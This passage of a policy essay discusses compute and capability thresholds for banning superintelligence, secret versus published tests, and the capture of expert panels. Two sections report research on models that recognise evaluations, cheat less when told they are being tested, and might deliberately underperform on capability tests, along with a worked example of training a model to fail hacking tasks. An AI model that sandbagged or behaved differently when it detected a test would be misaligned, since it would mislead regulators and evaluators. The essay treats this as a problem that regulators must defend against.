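Adding up the computation from every stage also has drawbacks. If a small firm takes a model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 2 × 10²³ to make it safer, the total passes 10²⁵. The industry paper warned that companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold. The firm may not know how close it is to the threshold, because the original developer has no duty to tell it how much computation the model took.

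Alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from varied benchmarks into a single measure of capability, using a statistical method that finds what the scores have in common. This measure would detect an efficient model like R1, but developers can train for known benchmarks, and models soon become too capable for them to measure, as happened with METR's tasks. Another study, summarised in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, proposes giving more weight to how many people use a model. Counting users suits harms such as misinformation, but a superintelligence could be dangerous even with no users.

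*Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, published by the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that thresholds based on training computation may lock in particular technologies and business models. The objection has some merit, because a company that can choose between a longer training run and more computation at the time of use has a reason to prefer the latter if the law counts only training computation.

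These weaknesses are tolerable when crossing the threshold leads to a notification and some questions, because the Commission can correct a bad classification afterwards. They would matter more if crossing it were a crime.

### American thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. An annex on superintelligence could likewise set lower thresholds for the most worrying kinds of training. The order required the Commerce Secretary to replace these provisional thresholds and update them regularly. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept 10²⁶ for reporting, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the original thresholds were never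 revised.

California came closest to giving experts real power over an AI threshold. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required a state agency to update the bill's compute thresholds every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

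Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and leaves the compute threshold for the legislature to set. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 had a separate test for distilled models, covering those whose computation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53.

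| Law | Training threshold | Main effect | Who can revise it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Unchanged since 2023 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological data | Reports to the federal government | Commerce Secretary | Revoked in January 2025 |
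| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans, incident reports | Legislature, with yearly advice | First advice due by January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans, incident reports | Legislature | Not yet in force |

California's arrangement looks weaker than the EU's because the department can only advise. But the department must send legislators a recommendation every year, even if it is to leave the definition unchanged. The Commission has more power but no such yearly requirement. The first Californian recommendation will be an early test of whether the power to act or the duty to report matters more.

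### Explaining the delay

One possible explanation is that legislators can give an institution the power to update a number but cannot make it willing to do so. Raising the threshold would release companies from safety duties soon after AI agents had broken out of their test environments. Lowering it would anger France, Germany and much of the industry. Leaving it unchanged requires no decision or published reasons. This explanation fits the record well. The Commission had its own experts' advice, a proposed figure and pressure from two of the largest member states, yet it did not change the threshold, though it acted on other parts of the AI rules when a deadline forced it to.

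The other explanation is that the Commission's power to designate individual models made a new threshold less urgent. A slightly outdated threshold would do little harm if the Commission could designate dangerous models that fell below it. In that case, one would expect it to have designated efficient models such as R1, but it does not appear to have done so. Timing may partly explain this, since the rules did not apply until August 2025, when R1 was no longer among the leading models. But designation can only add models to the stricter class, so it could not have resolved most of the complaints, which were that the class was already too large.

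A company above the compute threshold can ask for an exception, which would help with that complaint. Bengio and others still wanted a rebuttal mechanism added, so they presumably did not think the existing one was enough. Deciding exceptions one by one also takes more work than changing a number, and the AI Office has few people to do it. Designation and rebuttal may have made updating the threshold feel less urgent to officials, but they do not appear to have substituted for an update.

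The late start of enforcement may have mattered more than either power. Until August 2026 the AI Office could not fine companies above the threshold, so an outdated threshold affected them less than it does now. Staff shortages and worries about Europe's competitiveness also slowed the Act as a whole, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has said the Commission's working methods do not suit such fast-changing technology.

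The European delay left in place a threshold that industry wanted relaxed, perhaps because officials decided not to relax it. That could reassure someone who wants a strict ban, but a ban on superintelligence would need regular reductions in its threshold. An expert body that left the threshold unchanged, as the Commission has, would in effect loosen the ban.

Drafters could make inaction harder by setting a date on which the expert body must publish either a new threshold or its reasons for keeping the old one. The closest requirement in the EU's rules is a report on how the Commission has used its delegated powers, due nine months before the first five-year term of those powers ends. That is around 1 November 2028, almost five years after negotiators chose the 10²⁵ threshold.

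## Publishing or classifying the thresholds

The principle of legality requires that people be able to know what the law forbids, but publishing each new threshold can also do harm. A developer who knows the exact test can train a model to do badly on it, and one who knows a computation limit can plan training runs just below it. A published annex may also help people who want to build the banned system. If an expert body cuts its computation limit tenfold because of a new technique, other laboratories can infer that such a gain is possible and start looking for it, even if the body keeps the technique secret.

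Airport and nuclear regulators publish their requirements but withhold details that would help an attacker. An expert body could similarly publish its thresholds and keep its test questions secret, though secret questions are less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

### Tennis racquets at Vienna airport

On 25 September 2005, staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis racquets in his cabin baggage. He boarded with them anyway, and staff ordered him off the plane. A published EU regulation of 2002 banned certain items in general terms, including "baseball clubs or similar instruments". The European Commission had put more detailed rules in a secret annex to a 2003 regulation. When it amended the annex in 2004, it wrote in the preamble that passengers needed clear information about banned items, but it kept the new version secret too.

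Heinrich went to court in Austria, and the Austrian judges asked the European Court of Justice whether unpublished rules could bind him. According to the Court's *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009), the annex had no binding force insofar as it sought to impose obligations on individuals. Because the annex had not been published, the Court declined to say whether it had changed the list of banned items.

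The ruling left room for some secrecy. The European Court of Justice's *Gottfried Heinrich* (2009) explains that the 2002 regulation required officials to keep three kinds of measure secret: acceptance tests and performance criteria for equipment, procedures containing sensitive information, and detailed criteria for exemptions. Officials shared these only with interested parties who needed to know. The list of things passengers may not carry didn't fall into any of these categories, so the Commission had no power to keep it secret. Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, the court's adviser in the case, had wanted a harsher result. The court's *Advocate General Sharpston suggests that the implementing regulation on aviation security* (2008) reports that she thought the judges should declare the regulation non-existent because of its "persistent and deliberate non-publication".

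The Commission gave way four months after her opinion, before the judges ruled, and published many of its secret measures. According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 820/2008* (2008), a review had found that these "need not be kept secret". The new public list includes cricket bats, fishing rods and kayak paddles but not tennis racquets, though a racquet might count as a "blunt instrument capable of causing injury". Staff may also turn away a passenger with an unlisted item that worries them. Screening procedures and equipment specifications stayed secret, in a separate decision addressed to the member states.

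Heinrich was not on trial for a crime, and the ruling rests partly on a treaty rule about publishing EU regulations. But the judges also relied on legal certainty, which matters even more when the penalty is prison. The Commission's review also shows the risk of classifying too much, since officials had kept many rules secret for five years without needing to.

### Secret details at nuclear plants

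American nuclear plants must be able to repel a hypothetical attack called the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described this threat in general terms in its public rules since 1979. The current rule, for instance, assumes that attackers may split into several teams and enter at several points. The details are in documents that are "not publicly available", according to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005). When the NRC (2022) revised its guidance on the threat, it gave access only to the affected plants and to people with security clearance and a need to know.

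This arrangement can work quickly enough. The NRC sent plants orders with a revised threat in April 2003 and had approved all their new security plans by the end of October 2004 (NRC, 2009). It kept the details from the public to hide them from attackers, but the operators who had to follow the rules could read them. With a secret limit on AI, the regulator would often be hiding the details from the companies that had to obey it, which is much harder to justify.

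Secrecy also made it hard to tell whether the industry had influenced the standard. In 2006, Congress's auditors at the GAO found that NRC staff had changed some recommendations after feedback from the industry, which had objected to including certain weapons. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* concluded that the process at least "created the appearance" that the changes reflected what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against. Residents near a plant couldn't check either account because they couldn't see the recommendations.

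Congress had already responded to broader worries about plant security by listing criteria that the NRC had to consider when it revised the threat that plants must defend against. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, Congress also required mock attacks at least every three years. A mock attack shows whether a plant's defences work without revealing the details to the public.

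The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the quantities of plutonium and uranium that guide its inspections. Critics can therefore argue that its figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium is too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6. Publishing the figures does little to help a would-be bomb maker, whose main difficulty is getting the plutonium.

### Training a model to fail

Most research on gaming AI tests concerns companies that want high scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that public tests can leak into training data, sometimes deliberately, so that models memorise the answers. Under a ban, an accidental leak would hurt the developer by making a harmless model seem closer to the limit, and a dishonest developer would train the model to fail the tests.

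Suppose an annex forbids any model that can solve more than half of 200 published hacking tasks. A company's model can solve 140 of them, or 70%. The company trains it to fail 50 of those, so the model now solves 90, or 45%, and passes. It would still solve about 140 of 200 new tasks of the same difficulty, so inspectors who kept such a set secret would see a gap of about 25 percentage points, far too large to be chance.

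An expert body that keeps its test questions secret must constantly replace them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) recommends that regulators require tests that are not in the training data, and suggests that a sound private comparison needs at least 100 to 200 questions per subject, written after the model's training data ends. ControlAI's draft requires four skills, so an expert body would need 400 to 800 new questions for each generation of models.

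A developer intent on cheating could also train the model to fail anything that looks like a hacking test. New questions in the same style would not expose this, so inspectors would have to disguise the test as ordinary work.

### Models that recognise tests

Disguising tests as real use is getting harder. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The models ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best.

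On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that simply telling AI agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured shifted their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. For an expert body, hiding what a test measures may therefore matter more than hiding that it is a test.

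In a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added one sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version. This result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, though it seems to conflict at first, because the added sentence also hints at what the test measures. peralice calls the work very tentative.

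These experiments mostly concern whether a model behaves well. An annex would more often measure what a model can do, and a model might deliberately underperform on such tests. Publishing the thresholds could increase that risk. Developers train models on text from the internet, which would include the published annex, so a future model might learn that a high score in hacking can lead a court to order its destruction. It is unknown whether any model would act on that, but an expert body should not assume that a low score proves a lack of ability.

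An annex should specify what happens when an evaluation produces no usable score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. If an inconclusive test counted as a pass, developers would benefit from models that are good at spotting tests. If it counted as a failure, an honest company could lose its model because the inspectors wrote an unconvincing test. The expert body could instead suspend further training until it had better evidence.

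### Secrecy in the British bill

ControlAI's draft combines public rules with secret tests. The government would publish the regulations as statutory instruments, so developers could read any evaluation methods and thresholds in them. Section 25 lets inspectors test a model without the developer watching or recording. They can also forbid the developer to keep or disclose the test's design, content or detailed results. The Home Secretary may release only high-level or aggregated conclusions, and these must not let anyone work out the test methods.

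This would make the tests harder to game, but it would also make it harder for a company to defend itself at trial. When a court decides whether a company was reckless, section 8 requires it to consider any failure to act on "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". The inspectors may have told the company only that its model had scored too high. Its lawyers would want to check whether the questions were faulty, but section 25 has no exception for defendants. British prosecutors can ask a judge for permission to withhold sensitive material, but under *R v H* (2004) they must disclose it or drop the case if the trial would otherwise be unfair. ControlAI could reduce the problem by letting security-cleared experts for the defence examine the questions and repeat the test.

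Section 35 lets the Home Secretary add a restricted annex to the annual international report for material that could harm national security, international relations or the fight against serious crime. Despite its name, this annex would set no thresholds, so nobody could be convicted of breaking it, but it might contain the best evidence that a threshold was wrong. Section 34 gives the full emergency plans to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material. Section 35 doesn't require the restricted annex to be shared with the committee. Adding that requirement would let at least a few legislators compare the public thresholds with the secret evidence.

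### Three designs

| | Everything public | Public limit, secret test items | Secret limit, individual notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Developers can check for themselves | Developers know the rule but not their exact score | Only notified developers know the rule |
| Gaming | Easy for capability tests | Harder, unless the model recognises the test | Hard at first; easier after many rulings |
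| Outside scrutiny | Anyone can check limits and tests | Anyone can check the limit; few can check the tests | Only cleared reviewers |
| Capture | Easiest to detect | Possible through leaked questions | Hardest to detect |

Full publication suits computation limits because inspectors check them by counting chips and hours, and training can't make a chip seem slower than it is. Companies would plan runs just under the limit, such as 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP under a limit of 10²⁴. This is a problem only if such runs are dangerous, which would mean the limit is too high, and the expert body can guard against that by building in a margin. A sudden cut would also give rivals a clue about the discovery that prompted it, so the body can change limits on fixed dates and by amounts that don't match any one discovery.

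For capability limits, a public limit with secret questions seems best. The expert body would publish the skill, the difficulty of the tasks, the pass mark and some sample questions, so that companies could write practice tests. A model whose true success rate is below the limit could still exceed it by chance. If the limit is half of 200 tasks, the probability is about 7% for a model with a true rate of 45%, and under 0.2% for one with a true rate of 40%. A company could protect itself by staying ten percentage points below the limit, and a retest with new questions would catch most of the remaining errors.

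The people who write secret questions gain considerable power. *Benchmarking is Broken* points out that private tests leave one curator in control of access, updates and scoring, and that AI evaluations lack the appeals that people have in important exams. A curator could also leak questions to a favoured company. If the questions were not dangerous, publishing each set after its last use would let outsiders look for faults and suspicious results.

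Companies may be reluctant to hand over a valuable model for testing. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a system that runs the test inside protected hardware, so that the evaluator doesn't see the model and the developer doesn't see the questions. The system adds less than 5% to the computation. An early version worked in a 2024 pilot with AISI and Anthropic, but the pilot used only five questions and GPT-2, a very old model. The system also doesn't help a defendant who wants to know what the questions were.

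Under the third design, the expert body would keep the limit secret, notify the developers it knew about and answer private questions about planned work. The nuclear version works because the NRC licenses every plant and knows who runs it. An AI start-up might cross a secret limit before the body knew the company existed. Even at a notified company, engineers without clearance could unknowingly cross the limit because they weren't allowed to read it.

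Private rulings would also reveal the limit to whoever asked most often. Suppose it lies somewhere between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a range of two orders of magnitude. Each well-chosen question about a planned run halves the range, so after seven questions it is

2 ÷ 2⁷ ≈ 0.016 orders of magnitude

which is a factor of about 1.04. A large company with seven projects could find the limit to within 4%, while a newcomer with one project would learn very little. Rivals could not see the rulings, so they could not tell whether the body treated everyone alike.

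### Secrecy and criminal punishment

Some people would object that any secrecy is incompatible with criminal law. They are right about the rules developers must obey, because a state should not imprison a developer for crossing a limit the developer had no way to discover, however dangerous publication might be.

Criminal law does not require the state to publish how it detects offences. Police may hide where they measure speed, for example, even though the speed limit is public. Regulators could similarly keep test questions secret, as long as the forbidden level of skill is public and the defence can challenge the measurement.

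A court can sometimes enforce a rule against someone even if the public cannot read it. Britain's Statutory Instruments Act 1946 gives defendants a defence if the government had not issued the regulation they broke. The defence fails if officials had taken reasonable steps to inform the public, people likely to be affected or the person charged of the regulation's substance. In the United States, wilfully breaking a Nuclear Regulatory Commission security order can be a crime even if the public has never seen the order's details.

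A secret limit could support a conviction if the crime were disobeying a notice that the company had received. ControlAI's emergency orders take this form, since disobeying one would be a crime. Using secrecy this way is reasonable when a new technique is too dangerous to describe in public. The expert body should then have to publish a general limit covering the same danger within a fixed time, so that one company is not left under a rule its competitors have never seen.

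## Industry and political influence on expert bodies

An expert body will come under pressure whether or not it publishes its limits. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts industry's influence on policymakers as capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. A company that persuades a panel to correct a mistaken limit has therefore influenced the panel without capturing it. People need some agreement on what a limit should have been before they can call it captured, and that agreement is hard to reach. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals.

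Capture can make a limit too strict as well as too loose. Suppose a company that has already trained a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP urges the panel to cut the limit to 3 × 10²³ and exempt existing models. The cut looks cautious, but it also stops rivals from building anything comparable. In 1971, the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of companies using regulation against competitors. Wei and colleagues heard this concern about AI in only three of their 17 interviews, and most of the experts worried more about weak rules or none. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also questions whether technology companies want such barriers, and predicts pressure from groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and media companies. A lawyers' association might want a limit low enough to stop AI from drafting contracts, even though that ability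 has little to do with superintelligence.

### Routes of influence

Companies can place sympathetic people on a panel and can also influence members who have never worked for them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those who know most, which in AI are mainly the dominant companies. In nine of the interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts described companies managing what officials find out. For example, OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

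Companies can also influence officials through job prospects, because an official who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to offend it. Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the French AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act.

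Funding influences expert bodies more slowly, through the universities and think tanks that supply independent experts. One researcher recalled that, in a small group of people at an AI ethics conference who were very critical of corporate influence, a large share said they had at some point been affiliated with DeepMind. Politicians also have influence, since they usually appoint a panel's members and set its budget, and can sometimes dismiss the panel.

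Wei and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), where companies influence which problems officials discuss, and direct advocacy (13). Most did not think companies had captured US AI policy. None said that companies were trying to shape the structure of regulatory bodies, but hardly any such bodies existed at the time. A newer study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for known methods of corporate influence in news articles about major AI events. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers found 27 patterns. News reports can show what companies attempt in public, but they are poor evidence of how often those attempts succeed.

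### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The best figures on membership come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 with their reported financial interests. The last column below gives the results as probabilities, assuming that a member without financial ties supports the drug's maker half the time.

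| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the drug's maker, compared with no ties | Chance of voting for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The maker and its competitors | 1.16 times (could easily be chance) | 54% |
| The maker only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| On an advisory board for the maker only | 4.97 times | 83% |

These figures don't prove that money changed anyone's vote, because a company may invite doctors who already like its drugs onto its advisory board. In either case, though, someone choosing a panel would get members who lean the same way.

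The reassuring result for people with ties to several companies probably wouldn't apply to a computation limit. A drug company often loses sales when the FDA approves a rival's product, so a committee member's ties to competing companies may offset each other. AI companies also compete, but most of them would gain from a higher limit, so ties to several of them would give a member more reason to raise it.

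Suppose that three members of the 15-member body described earlier sit on a company's advisory board and favour its proposals 83% of the time. The other twelve vote as if tossing coins. If eight votes are enough to pass a proposal, one with no merit passes 71% of the time instead of 50%. If relaxing a limit takes twelve votes, the chance rises from 1.8% to only about 5%. A high voting threshold therefore gives some protection against biased members as well as mistaken ones, at least when the bias favours a looser limit.

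Other studies found less bias. An earlier analysis of 221 FDA meetings, reported by the Pink Sheet, a trade publication, found only a weak relationship between conflicts and votes, and concluded that excluding conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but under a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. It also found that after an act of Congress in effect kept conflicted experts off the committees, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. A strict exclusion rule can therefore make a committee more favourable to industry, perhaps because less expert members find fewer faults in a company's evidence.

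Conflict-of-interest rules for scientists can also miss a panel's other members. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these ties affected votes. But the public often couldn't have known about them, because the FDA's disclosure form barely covers such links and the agency has never published the waivers it grants for them. A civil society seat on an AI panel could similarly go to someone whose charity depends on an AI company, or on a donor who wants a permanent ban.

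These FDA advisory committees advise on one product at a time, and the agency doesn't always follow their advice. Far more money would depend on each vote of a body that could forbid a whole class of training runs, so companies would have more reason to try to influence its members. But the members might also take more care, knowing that nobody would correct them afterwards. Studies of advisory votes can't show which effect would be stronger.

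### Industry experts and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises governments on how quickly industry can replace the listed chemicals. Many of its experts have come from industry. The disclaimer in the UNEP panel's *The Implications to the Montreal Protocol of the Inclusion of HFCs* (1999) covers both the panel's members and "the companies and organisations that employ" them.

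The panel still reported results that favoured stricter limits. In 1998 it had projected that HCFC use would reach 163,000 tonnes by 2015. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* reports that the panel later warned the figure could exceed 700,000. Governments then asked what an earlier phase-out would achieve. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2007), a campaign group, the panel answered that moving it forward by 15 years could save 468,000 tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. With practical measures such as fixing leaks in refrigerators, the ozone layer might recover up to 7.1 years sooner. In September 2007 governments agreed to bring the phase-out forward by about a decade.

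Industry's interests were divided, which probably helped the Montreal Protocol's expert panels. Companies that used ozone-depleting chemicals wanted reliable replacements, and those that sold replacements gained from a faster phase-out, so an engineer who called a substitute impossible might serve on the same panel as one who had already installed it. But commercial interest did not always serve the public. Many replacements were HFCs, which warm the climate, and governments had to agree in 2016 to phase them down.

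A superintelligence panel could recruit engineers from organizations that use AI but don't train the largest models, such as hospitals and banks. These engineers would have less to gain from a loose limit, but they would also know less about the training runs the limit is meant to stop.

### Ministers who dismiss their advisers

Political pressure can distort advice even when no company is involved. British ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they reclassify a drug, but they need not follow its advice. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a stricter class against the council's recommendation. That October the council's chairman, David Nutt, said in a lecture that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. The Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, removed him within days, saying he had "lost confidence" in Nutt's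 advice (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). Nutt accused the government of misleading the public (Laurance, 2009, *Sacked*).

Nutt was talking about how harmful a drug is, the subject the council existed to advise on, though Johnson could reasonably argue that an adviser should not campaign against a policy that ministers have settled. *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) reports that two members resigned in protest and that the government ordered an inquiry into the council's future operation. The Home Secretary is also the minister who would write the thresholds in ControlAI's draft.

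More recently, in June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccine use and chose new ones. He has said that conflicts of interest "plagued" the committee, but its members' reported conflicts had fallen from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, according to BioSpace's *Conflicts of Interest in Vaccine Committees Have Been Plunging for Decades*. A federal judge, Brian Murphy, later found that the new committee was not "fairly balanced", which US law requires advisory committees to be (Georgetown University Center for Children and Families, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). AJMC (2026) reports that only six of the new committee's 15 members seemed to have meaningful experience with vaccines.

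The judge's order kept Kennedy's appointees off the committee but also left it unable to work. In October 2026 a government lawyer told an appeals court that the committee was not meeting, because the judge might block new appointments too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). If a court suspended a superintelligence panel for a year, nobody could update its computation limit.

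The balance rule might not protect a powerful panel. An order by Murphy (2026), in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, quotes the Supreme Court's remark that another health panel "ceased to be an advisory committee" when Congress let it issue binding recommendations. A superintelligence panel whose decisions bind companies would probably fall outside the rule for the same reason, so Congress would have to write requirements for balance and expertise into the ban itself.

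### Finding people to serve

Few people know how the largest training runs work, and most of them work for the companies that carry them out. Those companies also have unreleased models, so an outside expert may be judging the technology by older ones. Some companies let government testers examine models before release, but they can withdraw this voluntary access when the results become inconvenient. A panel would need a legal right to test models, like the one ControlAI's draft gives inspectors.

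Many experts outside AI companies have publicly taken sides on superintelligence. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* uses the term "intellectual bias" for members whose convictions, rather than their finances, might keep them from judging fairly. Signing a call to ban superintelligence or publicly dismissing the danger could look like this kind of bias. A panel that excluded everyone who had done either, along with everyone with ties to an AI company, would have very few qualified candidates left.

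Supporting a ban should not disqualify someone from helping to apply it, just as approving of the law against fraud does not disqualify a judge from hearing fraud cases. But a member who has campaigned for a particular numerical limit should not vote on that limit, though they could still explain the evidence to the panel. The same rule should apply to a member who has argued that no limit is ever justified.

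### Safeguards

Japan's health ministry has a graded conflict-of-interest rule for a council that advises on medicines. *Payments From Pharmaceutical Companies to Authors Involved in the Valsartan Scandal* explains that a member who receives ¥500,000 or more from one company loses the right to vote, and at ¥5 million the member loses the seat. This lets the council keep some experts who would have to leave if any payment disqualified them. But someone who took ¥400,000 from each of ten companies could still vote. An AI panel should add up payments from the whole industry, since its companies share an interest in looser limits. It should also count shares, which may be worth much more to a former employee than any fee.

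It is harder to write a rule for balanced appointments. The UN considers both geography and expertise in choosing members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists the 40 people Guterres proposed. They came from countries as varied as Nigeria, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with two each from Germany and the United States. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

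Desmarais (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly approved the list of experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because of a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments voted on the list as a whole, which made it harder to block one candidate but also gave them no way to remove one they distrusted.

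Wide membership gives countries without large AI companies a reason to trust the panel's reports. It does little to win over the United States, which has most of the leading developers and voted against the panel even though it can only publish assessments. The United States would probably demand far more than two of 40 seats on a body that could forbid its companies' work.

Fixed terms protect members from dismissal if the law also limits the grounds for removing them. With 15 members on staggered five-year terms, three seats come up each year, so a new minister could not appoint a majority until the third round. Fixed terms may offer less protection in the United States, where courts have widened the president's power to dismiss officials. Limits on taking industry jobs afterwards would reduce the influence of future employers on members, but a long ban would discourage researchers whose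 skills date quickly from serving.

The most useful safeguard is probably a permanent testing staff with its own computers and salaries close to the industry's. The panel could use the staff's measurements to check a company's claim instead of deciding whether to trust it. The staff would need a protected budget, since a minister who disliked its findings could otherwise cut its funding.

A panel should publish how each member voted, with reasons and dissents. Pham-Kanter could look for bias only because the FDA had records of its members' votes and financial interests. But named votes expose members to pressure from ministers and future employers, which is another reason to protect their terms.

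Ministers who reject the panel's advice should have to explain why. British ministers are already expected to do this under principles for scientific advice adopted in 2010 after the Nutt affair, but they can satisfy a general duty with a sentence about wider considerations, or delay a reply indefinitely. A statute could instead give the minister 60 days to answer the panel's evidence in writing, and bring the proposed limit into force if the minister does not reply.
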